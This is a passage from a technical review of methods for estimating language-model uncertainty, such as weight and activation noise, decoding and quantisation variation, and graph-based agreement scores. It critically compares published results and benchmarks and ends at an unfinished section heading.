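### An attempt to separate the prompt from the model

Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, used decoding to divide uncertainty by cause in classification tasks where the prompt includes a few solved examples. They attributed uncertainty from the choice of examples to the data (aleatoric uncertainty) and uncertainty from the weights or decoding configuration to the model (epistemic uncertainty).

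Their estimator repeats the task with L different sets of examples. For each set j, it decodes several answers, reads the probability of the label in each, and combines these into one distribution over the labels, pⱼ. The two scores are

"epistemic" = (1/L) Σⱼ H[pⱼ]

"aleatoric" = H[combined distribution over all sets] − (1/L) Σⱼ H[pⱼ]

These two terms have the same form as those in the Bayesian split, but the names are swapped. If two sets of examples lead to confident but opposite predictions, the disagreement is epistemic under the Bayesian split, but Ling and colleagues call it aleatoric because the examples caused it. If the model gives even odds with every set, they class all the uncertainty as epistemic, even when the question is about a fair coin.

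Ling and colleagues also never varied the decoding settings in their experiments. They could not sample different weights, so they used the ten answers from a single beam search instead, all produced with the same weights and settings. In an appendix, they propose varying temperature and top-p for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, and splitting the variance of the answers into two parts, but they report no results for this method.

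The main tests used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on five classification datasets, with two ways of choosing the examples. Average AUROC over these 30 combinations was 0.68 for the "epistemic" score, 0.61 for the "aleatoric" score, 0.61 for semantic entropy and 0.49 for token entropy. The "epistemic" score is itself an entropy, and it probably beats token entropy because it uses only the label and averages over four sets of examples, not because it contains any information about decoding.

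Another experiment casts doubt on the attribution. The researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter model an emotion-classification task with examples from an unrelated grammar task. Because the examples were wrong for the task, the score attributed to them should have identified these prompts best, but its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.94 for the score attributed to the model.

### Why a setting is not a second opinion

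The user's choice of temperatures alone can change the measured disagreement, while the model's knowledge stays the same. If we treat one model at two temperatures as two copies and apply the Bayesian split to the token with logits 2, 1 and 0, the disagreement is 0.088 nats for temperatures of 0.5 and 2, but 0.002 nats for 0.9 and 1.1. This is a problem for *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), which still describes changing the temperature, like changing the prompt, as adding information about epistemic uncertainty.

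If two tokens have equal logits and no others matter, their probabilities are 0.5 at every temperature, so the disagreement is zero. A model with no information about which of two answers is right would therefore appear to have no epistemic uncertainty. Ou and colleagues avoid this confusion by listing SPUQ under input and decoding rather than weights.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that sampling one model reveals ambiguity in the data, while disagreement between models reveals a model's limitations. Combining the two estimated uncertainty better than sampling alone across a wide range of models and datasets. Even separate models can agree on a mistake if they had similar training data, and one model can repeat a mistake under two decoding settings because its training is the same in both.

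### How the decoding strategy affects an ordinary score

The decoding strategy also determines which text an output-side method scores. In *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe tested whether the strategy affects how useful sequence probability and average token entropy are. They compared nine deterministic strategies on trivia questions, news summaries, German-to-English translation and programming.

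Besides greedy and beam search, the strategies include several that alter the choice of token. Contrastive search takes the k most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × probability − α × greatest similarity to an earlier hidden state

which discourages repetition. Contrastive decoding penalises tokens that a much smaller model also favours. DoLa contrasts the final layer's prediction with that of an earlier layer, in the hope of bringing out factual knowledge.

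The study used the prediction-rejection ratio instead of AUROC because translations and summaries are not simply right or wrong. This ratio compares the quality of the outputs that remain after rejecting the most uncertain ones first with the quality that would remain after rejecting the worst ones first. A score of 100 is perfect, and a negative score means the method tends to reject good outputs before bad ones. The table gives averages over seven combinations of task and quality measure, three of them for translation. The printed averages for Llama 2 do not match the individual results, so the Llama 2 columns here are recalculated from those results.

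| Strategy | Llama 2 7B, probability | Llama 2 7B, entropy | Llama 3 8B, probability | Llama 3 8B, entropy | Zephyr 7B, probability | Zephyr 7B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 24.6 | 18.9 | 23.6 | 22.4 | 30.5 | 26.8 |
| Beam search | 23.5 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 4.2 | 26.5 | 22.5 |
| Contrastive search | 24.5 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| Contrastive decoding | 24.1 | 30.5 | −19.1 | 15.4 | – | – |
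| DoLa | 23.4 | 14.7 | 19.7 | 18.0 | 30.8 | 25.4 |

Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that contrastive search gives the best uncertainty estimates on average. Its lead over greedy decoding is only 0.4 to 1.3 points on Llama 3 and Zephyr, and on Llama 2 greedy decoding matches it when the score is sequence probability. They also chose contrastive search's α from three values separately for each task and quality measure, while greedy decoding has nothing to tune, and this difference alone could explain a small lead.

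Llama 2's highest average was 30.5, for contrastive decoding scored by entropy, and it comes mostly from translation. When translation quality was measured with BLEU, which scores word overlap with a reference translation, entropy had a ratio of 58 under contrastive decoding and 31 under greedy decoding. But contrastive decoding produced worse translations, with a BLEU score of 12.0 compared with 17.4 for greedy decoding. A strategy can get a better ratio by producing more outputs that are obviously bad, so a better ratio doesn't mean it generates better text.

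Beam search did relatively better on a version of Llama 3 that had only supervised fine-tuning than on the version also trained with human feedback. On code, nearly all the ratios for the three main models were negative, although that test had only 164 problems.

In a small test on Llama 2, switching from greedy decoding to random sampling had almost no effect. The average ratio for sequence probability over five results was 31.2 with greedy decoding, 30.8 with temperature sampling and 31.0 with top-p sampling. All of these experiments measured how decoding affects existing uncertainty scores. None used the change in an answer between strategies as a score, so they don't show whether an answer that stays the same across strategies is more likely to be right.

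### Running the same model at lower precision

Users can also change a model's numerical precision. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory, so it perturbs the weights themselves. A common form divides each row of a weight matrix into groups and rounds each weight to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced values between its group's minimum and maximum, where b is the number of bits. If a group runs from −0.03 to 0.03, the spacing is about 0.001 with 6 bits and 0.004 with 4 bits.

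In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested whether disagreement between copies of a model at two precisions reveals errors. An 8-bit copy of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 8,398 multiple-choice questions, 49.5 per cent of them correctly, and a lower-precision copy read the same prompts. The uncertainty score was one minus the probability that the lower-precision copy gave to the 8-bit copy's answer.

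| Bits in the second copy | Its accuracy (%) | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 36.8 | 50.6 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 74.3 | 0.472 |

The entropy of the 8-bit copy's own answer, which requires no second copy, had an AUROC of 0.686 on the same questions. On questions not used to choose the settings, AUROC was 0.684 for disagreement and 0.682 for entropy. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the values were 0.766 and 0.767. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 on the smaller model, so entropy already contains most of the information in disagreement. Combining disagreement with the 8-bit copy's confidence scores raised AUROC over entropy by 0.009 on the smaller model and by a statistically uncertain 0.003 on the larger one.

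In individual cases, the probability can fall for a wrong answer or for a correct one. On a question about the philosopher John Stuart Mill, the 8-bit copy gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.894, and the 6-bit copy gave that answer 0.361. But on an easy question about water vapour in rising air, the probability of a correct answer fell from 0.816 to 0.309.

Khan and T also replaced the 4-bit rounding with Gaussian noise of the same overall size. AUROC ranged from 0.531 to 0.649 over three noise draws, compared with 0.550 for rounding, so they found no evidence that rounding works differently from random noise. Showing the 8-bit copy the options in a different order on the second run worked better, with an AUROC of 0.732 on the smaller model and 0.809 on the larger. The experiment covered only two small models and simulated the rounding with a simple method, so better quantisation or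 a larger model could give different results.

### Changing which experts a model uses

In mixture-of-experts models, the routing can also be varied. Each mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a slight disturbance can change which one is selected and send the token through different weights. *Variational Routing* (2026) reports that ordinary routing is brittle to noise in the input. Its method replaces the router's fixed decisions with a learned probability distribution, without having to model uncertainty in the experts' own weights.

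*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) applies several Bayesian methods to the router, including Monte Carlo dropout and distributions over the experts' scores, and tests the router's uncertainty as a signal. The router may be uncertain about which experts to choose even when the answer is not uncertain, because two experts can produce nearly the same output. Measuring how much the token probabilities change when the experts change would show whether the choice of experts affects the answer.

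## Does instability show what the model does not know?

Treating a perturbation score as a measure of missing knowledge depends on the following argument. Training data constrain some combinations of weights and leave others free, and a perturbed copy is supposed to fit those data about as well as the original model. If such copies give different answers, the data did not settle the question, so the model does not know the answer, whereas if they agree, the model does know it.

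Each part of this argument can fail. The noise may not produce copies that fit the data equally well, the copies may give different answers for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, and they may all give the same false answer.

### Equal noise is not a posterior

TokUR and the activation noise of Liu and colleagues both use noise whose size does not come from the training data. Liu and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a posterior narrows as training data accumulate. Since language models train on so much text, they think a narrow distribution around the trained weights should be a reasonable substitute for the posterior.

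But a posterior can be narrow in one direction and wide in another. Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights have a standard Gaussian prior, both inputs equal 1 in every training example, and the observed outputs have random errors with standard deviation 1. These data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. The table gives the standard deviation of the prediction for three inputs.

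| Input (x₁, x₂) | Posterior, 100 examples | Posterior, 10,000 examples | Equal noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| (3, 3) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

A hundred times more data makes the posterior ten times narrower for (1, 1) and (3, 3) but leaves it unchanged for (1, −1). Equal noise on both weights gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same score, although the data determine the answer only for (1, 1). It also makes (3, 3) look the most uncertain of the three. The posterior does concentrate in this example, but knowing that does not tell us its shape, which we need to distinguish known answers from unknown ones.

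The same point holds for larger models. Laplace-LoRA computes the covariance of the logits as JΣJᵀ, where J contains the slopes of the logits with respect to the weights and Σ is the covariance of the weights, estimated from the data. If every weight instead gets independent noise with the same variance σ², the variance of a single logit becomes σ²‖J‖². This measures how steeply the logit depends on the weights, but not how firmly the data determine them. TokUR adds noise only in the directions in which each weight matrix responds most strongly, but the data may have firmly determined the weights in those directions too.

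Steepness may still be related to knowledge, because training shapes J as well. Only experiments can show how closely.

Liu and colleagues tune the noise level to each task, which also fits poorly with the idea of a posterior. A posterior depends on the model and its training data, so its width cannot change with the test questions. Yet for Mistral-7B, the best upper limit on the noise was 0.03 for arithmetic, 0.07 for commonsense questions and 0.01 for trivia. They also tried one setting for all three tasks on Llama-3.2-3B, with noise of up to 30 per cent of the activations' magnitude. On arithmetic, this kept just over half of the gain from tuned noise, with an AUROC of 79.9, compared with 82.7 for tuned noise and 76.5 without noise.

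The form of the noise hardly matters. On commonsense questions with the same model, AUROC was 72.8 with uniform noise, 72.6 with bounded Gaussian noise and 72.3 with noise centred on zero, compared with 70.7 without noise. None of these distributions comes from the training data, so their similar results cannot confirm the Bayesian interpretation. One would expect such results if the noise mainly measures steepness.

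Even a posterior fitted carefully around one set of trained weights would leave out other solutions that training could have reached. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that members of an ensemble disagree less when they share more of their training before branching off. This limits ensembles of LoRA adapters, which share all their pretraining, as well as methods that approximate uncertainty around a single solution. Disagreement also shrinks as models grow, following a power law. A low uncertainty score from a large model may therefore partly reflect its size, and scores from models of different sizes are hard to compare.

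### Do the scores separate two kinds of uncertainty?

Liu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer GSM8K problems with noise and greedy decoding, and also with sampling and no noise. The answer entropies from the two settings had a correlation of 0.58, which they interpret as a sign that the two are complementary. They regard the noise entropy as mainly epistemic and the sampling entropy as mainly aleatoric.

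A correlation of 0.58 means that a linear fit on one score explains about a third of the variance in the other. Some of the rest is chance, because each entropy comes from only ten answers and would vary between runs. Comparing two runs of the same method would show how much. We also can't conclude from the correlation that the remaining difference is epistemic. If a model gives even odds for a fair coin, the slightest noise decides whether greedy decoding picks heads or tails, so noisy copies would disagree even though there is nothing left to learn.

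There is better evidence that noise adds something to sampling. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise did not improve detection further, while adding noise at 0.8 did. What it adds is harder to name. Liu and colleagues also shuffled the solved examples in the prompt, which they class as a test of aleatoric uncertainty. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Change | GSM8K | Commonsense | Trivia |
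|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 70.7 | 77.4 |
| Shuffled examples | 76.1 | 72.1 | 78.3 |
| Noise | 82.7 | 72.8 | 78.5 |
| Both | 82.8 | 73.0 | 79.2 |

On commonsense and trivia questions, the supposedly aleatoric change helped nearly as much as noise, the supposedly epistemic one. Noise had a large advantage only on arithmetic.

TokUR calculates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, and the two scores detect errors on mathematics problems about equally well. Their similar AUROC values do not prove that they measure the same thing, since each could detect different wrong answers. However, another experiment in the paper casts doubt on the aleatoric label. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B 5,500 mathematics questions, graded by how often a different model failed them in ten attempts. Both scores rose with difficulty, and both were higher for wrong answers than for right ones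 at every level. When a mathematics problem has one correct answer, there is no irreducible uncertainty about that answer, although the solution can be worded in many ways. An "aleatoric" score that predicts errors on such problems must therefore partly reflect what the model has failed to learn.

The pattern also appears in image classifiers. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe work by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The two kinds of estimate were about equally good for detecting unfamiliar images, a test of epistemic uncertainty, and for predicting where human labellers disagreed, a test of aleatoric uncertainty.

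### Errors that stay the same

Some wrong answers stay the same when a model is sampled repeatedly. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same wrong meaning. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

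Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because answers that all agree have almost no semantic entropy. Probes trained on the hidden states reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same set, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors.

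Self-consistent errors limit the performance of any score that relies on disagreement. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.9 on inconsistent errors and 0.5 on self-consistent ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.82 if a fifth of the errors are self-consistent, but 0.70 if half are. If increasing model size mainly removes inconsistent errors, the score's overall AUROC should fall as models improve.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, show one way such errors arise. They trained small models on invented biographies in which a person's surname predicted facts such as birthplace. The stronger this link was, the worse token probabilities, entropies and hidden-state probes became at detecting false statements. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

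Sampling models from a true posterior would not solve this problem. If nine in ten people with a certain surname come from one city, every model that fits the data should name that city when asked where a stranger with that surname comes from. The models would agree because the data firmly support the rule, even though the data contain nothing about that person. Agreement shows that the data determine the model's answer, but not that the model has learned where the person comes from.

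Current large models show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open-weight models questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the names in each question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the models answered more consistently and rated their confidence higher, even when they were wrong. For the two smaller models, most detection methods were barely better than guessing on the questions whose names appeared together most often.

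A confident error does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when other tests show that they have the correct knowledge. In *HACK* (2025), between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge were highly certain, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded from errors that recur however it is phrased. If rewording corrects an answer, the knowledge was already in the weights, so an unstable answer can mean that the model has the fact but does not retrieve it reliably.

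### Can perturbation catch a stable error?

Experiments with weight and activation noise usually report one AUROC for all errors, which hides how well they detect errors that stay stable under the noise. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) defines a "stubborn" hallucination as a wrong answer whose probabilities barely change when noise is added to the embeddings. By that definition, a method that looks for changes in the probabilities under such noise will miss it.

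They look instead at the gradient, which shows how the loss on the model's own answer would change with the weights of its last layer. Their hypothesis is that many different contexts support a well-learned fact, so small changes to the weights barely affect it. A memorised error has less support, so the loss around it should curve more sharply. The score is

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cosine similarity of g and g′)

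where g is the gradient without noise and g′ is the gradient with noise in the embeddings. A high score means that the gradient is large and that noise changes its direction.

To test this, Liew and colleagues kept only the questions where five answers sampled at temperature 1 closely agreed. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on these questions.

| Model and questions | Gradient score | Semantic entropy | Best of six baselines |
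|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.592 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.761 |

The gradient score came first every time, with a clear lead on SQuAD and leads of 0.005 to 0.027 elsewhere. So a perturbation can reveal some consistent errors, but it misses many. Selecting answers that agree under sampling also doesn't match the definition, because their probabilities may not be stable under noise.

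The theory also does not fully match the score. It assumes that the gradient g is zero before the noise is added, but then the score would be zero too. In practice, g shrinks as the answer's probability approaches 1, so the score partly measures ordinary confidence. Testing the length of g alone would show how much the noise contributes. However, Liew and colleagues found that the score had a correlation of 0.855 with directly measured curvature, which was on average 2.5 times as high for stubborn errors as for facts.

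They also warn that the score may flag rare facts, which a model may have memorised from very few examples. By the same reasoning, a popular misconception that appears in many contexts should score like a well-learned fact. The score would then reflect how widely the training text supports a statement, which is only a rough guide to whether the statement is true.

Comparing different models avoids part of this problem. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model's hidden states, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Noisy copies of one model lack this independence because they share the same training.

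### Some models can detect the noise

If a noisy copy were as plausible as the original, its activations should look like those of a normally trained model. Fornasiere and colleagues found that the activations often look different. When asked which of two sentences had been perturbed, all eight models could answer with about 80 per cent accuracy or more, and most reached 100 per cent.

In a harder test, the prompt contained one sentence and the model was asked whether anything had perturbed it. Without a perturbation, no model answered yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the strongest noise that left easy answers intact, most answered yes at least 95.9 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for dropout was 66 per cent.

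Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- The noise might draw a model towards the perturbed sentence whatever the question. But at strengths that left easy answers intact, the models still chose the unperturbed sentence when it was the right answer to a question about content.
- The noise might make a model say yes to everything. But when the correct answer was no, as in whether an English sentence was in French, no model said yes more than 17.1 per cent of the time.
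- The perturbed sentence might simply look improbable. But most models gave the second sentence a higher probability when it was perturbed than when it was not.

Two Qwen models could also tell dropout from noise to some extent without being shown examples, though this evidence is weaker. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the answer "dropout", and correctly chose "noise" only 4.4 per cent of the time at the lowest noise strength and 14.5 per cent at the highest. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise correctly up to 86.7 per cent of the time. None of 50 control pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern, and both models learned more slowly from examples when the correct labels were swapped.

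These results are evidence against treating a noisy copy as just another plausible model. Training adjusts each layer to the outputs of the layers before it. A different training run would produce different weights, but its layers would still be adjusted to one another. Random noise changes one layer's outputs without adjusting the next layer to match, and the mismatch is evidently still detectable in later layers.

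The evidence is indirect, however. Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed the activations of only one sentence, so the model could compare it with the rest of the prompt. TokUR changes weights, and Liu and colleagues perturb every token, so neither method leaves an undisturbed part for comparison. Noise too weak for the model to detect may also be enough for an uncertainty score. A useful control would take the activations for one sentence from a separately fine-tuned copy of the model. If the model detected those as easily as perturbed activations, detection would be weak evidence about whether a copy is plausible.

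### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

Some researchers doubt that a better posterior would settle the matter, because definitions of epistemic uncertainty differ. Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one that gives an event a probability of 1 and one that gives it a probability of 0. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum, 0.69 nats, if it is measured as disagreement between the models, but close to its minimum if it is measured by how many models remain plausible, since training has ruled out all the models in between. A third definition uses distance from the training data, which the example doesn't give enough information to measure.

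Aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that cannot be reduced, has a similar problem. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, more data will not remove the error, but a more flexible model will. Researchers disagree about whether such an error is irreducible. In conversation, the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can move from one turn to the next. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film was released, the answer depends on the country. A chatbot that must answer at once cannot reduce this uncertainty, but one that can ask which country the user means can.

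Whether disagreement is labelled aleatoric or epistemic also depends on what researchers vary. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), the model answers several clarified versions of a question, and disagreement between the answers counts as aleatoric. Disagreement between perturbed copies of a model counts as epistemic, although the arithmetic is the same. Liang and colleagues add that the division is meaningful only relative to a choice of inputs, outputs and possible models. Ou and colleagues call it "too crude" for language models because it can hide whether the problem is in the input or in what the model has learned.

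Others keep the distinction because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, and look up the answer or defer to someone else when it lacks a fact. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about a question's ambiguity to an uncertainty score improved error prediction for every model, dataset and score tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. But this information came from examples labelled for ambiguity, not from splitting the uncertainty score in two.

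Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms, which they consider useful in training and in choosing examples to label. They recommend starting from the task, such as deciding when to abstain, and using whichever scores help with it. On this view, TokUR or activation noise can be a good error detector without measuring epistemic uncertainty, and AUROC against correct answers is the right test. However, a high score then indicates only that the answer needs checking, not whether the system should search for a fact or ask the user what they meant.

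Testing the stronger interpretation requires a different experiment. Researchers could train a model on facts it lacks, then check whether its score falls on questions about those facts but stays high on questions that are ambiguous by design. Invented biographies like those of Wang and colleagues would suit this test because the researchers know exactly which people appeared in the training data.

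## How do these methods compare with scores read from the output?

If the aim is only to catch wrong answers, a perturbation score has to catch more errors than a score that leaves the model unchanged, whether or not it measures missing knowledge. Most of the evidence on this comes from papers that introduce a method and test it against baselines the same team chose and ran, so how they set up the comparison matters.

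### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives each method the same model, answers, marking rule, number of runs and access to labelled examples.

The number of runs is easy to overlook. Suppose a score is the share of extra runs that fail to reproduce the model's answer. Each extra run reproduces a right answer 80 per cent of the time and a wrong one 40 per cent of the time, and adding noise to the model changes neither figure. The AUROC is then:

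| Extra runs | Ordinary model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Ten noisy runs look far better than one ordinary run, although the noise contributes nothing. When Liu and colleagues tested activation noise, they avoided this problem by comparing ten noisy samples with ten ordinary ones.

The comparison also depends on which answers the researchers score. Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer. If eight of ten sampled answers are "10 cents" and two are "5 cents", a question-level score such as semantic entropy is the same for both answers, while TokUR and token entropy can differ between them. Testing only greedy answers mostly hides this weakness of question-level scores, because the greedy answer is usually the most common one among the samples.

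The rule for marking answers can also favour one kind of score. Exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if its wording is unusual. Unusual wording also tends to have a low probability, so exact matching makes token probabilities look better at finding errors than they are.

A fair comparison also has to give the baseline the same labels. Researchers who tune the noise strength on answers marked right or wrong use information that semantic entropy doesn't need, and CCPS needs thousands of marked answers. The baseline could use those labels to fit a temperature, for example, or to train a small classifier on ordinary token probabilities.

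### A benchmark of 21 methods

Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty methods under the same protocol. They tested two Qwen3 and two Llama 3.2 models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which they could access only through its developer's API. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

The four small models answered every question twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. Sixteen of the methods apply to direct answers. The other five are designed for reasoning chains, so only the reasoning setting includes all 21. DeepSeek-V3 gave only direct answers, and the team tested seven methods on it.

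The benchmark has seven measures. Three assess ranking: AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a user progressively rejects the most uncertain ones. Three assess calibration: the expected calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin, and the Brier score. The seventh, the average error rate of the answers that remain after rejection, is practically one minus the average accuracy (22.5 and 77.5 per cent in one case), so an overall ranking that uses all seven counts the same result twice.

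Two scores called Deg and EigV had the best average rank over the four small models, both with and without reasoning.

### How Deg and EigV measure agreement

Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed both scores in 2024. The model writes m answers to the same question. For each pair, a small classifier estimates the probability that each answer follows from the other. The average of these two probabilities is the pair's similarity wᵢⱼ, which is between 0 and 1. Every answer has a similarity of 1 to itself. The answers form a graph whose links are weighted by these similarities.

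The degree of an answer, dᵢ, is the sum of its similarities to all m answers. Deg is

Deg = 1 − (1/m²) Σᵢ dᵢ

which is the average dissimilarity over all pairs. If every similarity is 0 or 1, it is the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, have different meanings.

EigV uses the eigenvalues λₖ of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

EigV = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

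Here W contains the similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of the degrees. Each group of answers with no link to the others produces one zero eigenvalue, which adds 1 to the sum, so EigV is a graded count of the distinct meanings.

The table compares the two to semantic entropy for ten answers whose similarities are all 0 or 1. Semantic entropy here uses the share of answers in each group.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | Deg | EigV |
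|---|---|---|---|
| All with one meaning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Split 8 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 2 |
| Split 5 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |
| All different | 2.30 | 0.90 | 10 |

Deg distinguishes an even split from an uneven one, but EigV does not. Both can handle partial agreement, whereas semantic entropy requires deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. If two answers have a similarity of 0.5, Deg is 0.25 and EigV is 1.33.

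### What the benchmark found

The table gives AUROC averaged over the four small models, calculated from the separate results. NumSet counts the distinct meanings among the samples. BSDetector combines agreement among the samples with the model's own rating of its answer.

| Score | TriviaQA, direct | TriviaQA, reasoning | GSM8K, reasoning | HumanEval, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.777 | 0.848 | 0.812 | 0.549 |
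| EigV | 0.777 | 0.848 | 0.813 | 0.549 |
| NumSet | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.805 | 0.554 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.818 | 0.695 | 0.432 |
| BSDetector | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.865 | 0.513 |
| Sequence probability | 0.684 | 0.654 | 0.667 | 0.540 |
| Token entropy | 0.673 | 0.632 | 0.607 | 0.494 |

Deg and EigV perform almost identically, and counting distinct meanings does nearly as well as either. The graph adds little at this size of model, and most of the benefit comes from having several answers to compare. Semantic entropy does much worse than the others on GSM8K. The version in this benchmark weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, which can differ enormously for long solutions. This may explain the drop.

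The leading pair were not best in every test. BSDetector beat them on GSM8K with all four models when the models reasoned before answering. When Qwen3-4B answered TriviaQA directly, P(True) (0.858) and sequence probability (0.847) did best, while Deg reached 0.757. On HumanEval, every score in the table was close to guessing.

Ou and colleagues report that reasoning improved ranking measures by 16 per cent on average for methods that compare several answers and by 10 per cent for methods that use one. Sequence probability fell ten places in the overall ranking, and the five methods designed for reasoning chains finished near the bottom.

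The result may not fully carry over to large models. With DeepSeek-V3, Deg had an AUROC of 0.685 on GSM8K, 0.415 on HumanEval and only 0.573 on TriviaQA, where it scored higher with every small model. This may be partly because the model sometimes repeats the same wrong answer, an error that agreement between answers cannot reveal. The overall ranking excludes DeepSeek-V3.

Some of the published numbers may also be unreliable. Eccentricity, a third score computed from the same graph, had an AUROC between 0.19 and 0.22 on TriviaQA with reasoning. Reversing the score's ranking would give 0.78 to 0.81, so the benchmark probably used it with the wrong sign. In the reasoning runs, Deg and EigV have identical calibration errors and Brier scores in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, even where their AUROC values differ. The benchmark seems to have used the same confidence values for both.

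The benchmark also seems not to have always compared scores on the same answers. If a score is unrelated to correctness, the average accuracy after rejection equals the model's accuracy. When Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K directly, EigV was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.520, and the average accuracy after rejection was 4.5 per cent. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.593 and an average accuracy of 31.0 per cent. A ranking that weak could not raise accuracy from about 4 per cent to 31, so the model must have produced much better answers in the stated-confidence runs, possibly because it was asked for an answer and a confidence together. The reasoning results show no such mismatch.

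### Which perturbation methods took part

None of the 21 methods that Ou and colleagues ran changes the model's weights or activations. Their survey lists 11 Bayesian methods and 11 ensemble methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, BLoB, Laplace-LoRA, TFB and ensembles of LoRA adapters. It also lists SPUQ, which varies the prompt and the temperature. They ran none of these, and say they chose methods that apply to language models and have open or reproducible code. BLoB, Laplace-LoRA and TFB appear to meet both conditions, since Samplawski and colleagues ran all three in their benchmark.

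The paper's conclusion that Deg and EigV consistently outperform other approaches therefore applies only to output-side methods. It gives no evidence about whether they perform better or worse than weight noise.

The survey by Liang and colleagues has the same gap. It classifies TokUR, BLoB and LoRA ensembles, but its experiments test four existing scores, none of which perturbs the model. It also lists two projects that test many scores together: a 2025 evaluation of twelve inference-time methods by Xia and colleagues, and LM-Polygraph, a benchmarking framework by Vashurin and colleagues. A shared framework like LM-Polygraph would be a good place to compare perturbation methods with other scores.

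The closest we have to independent tests are papers in which one team runs another team's perturbation method as a baseline. Wen and colleagues ran TokUR this way, Miao and colleagues ran CCPS, and Samplawski and colleagues ran BLoB and TFB. Each team was also testing a method of its own, and a team usually knows best how to tune its own method.

### What access to the internals could add

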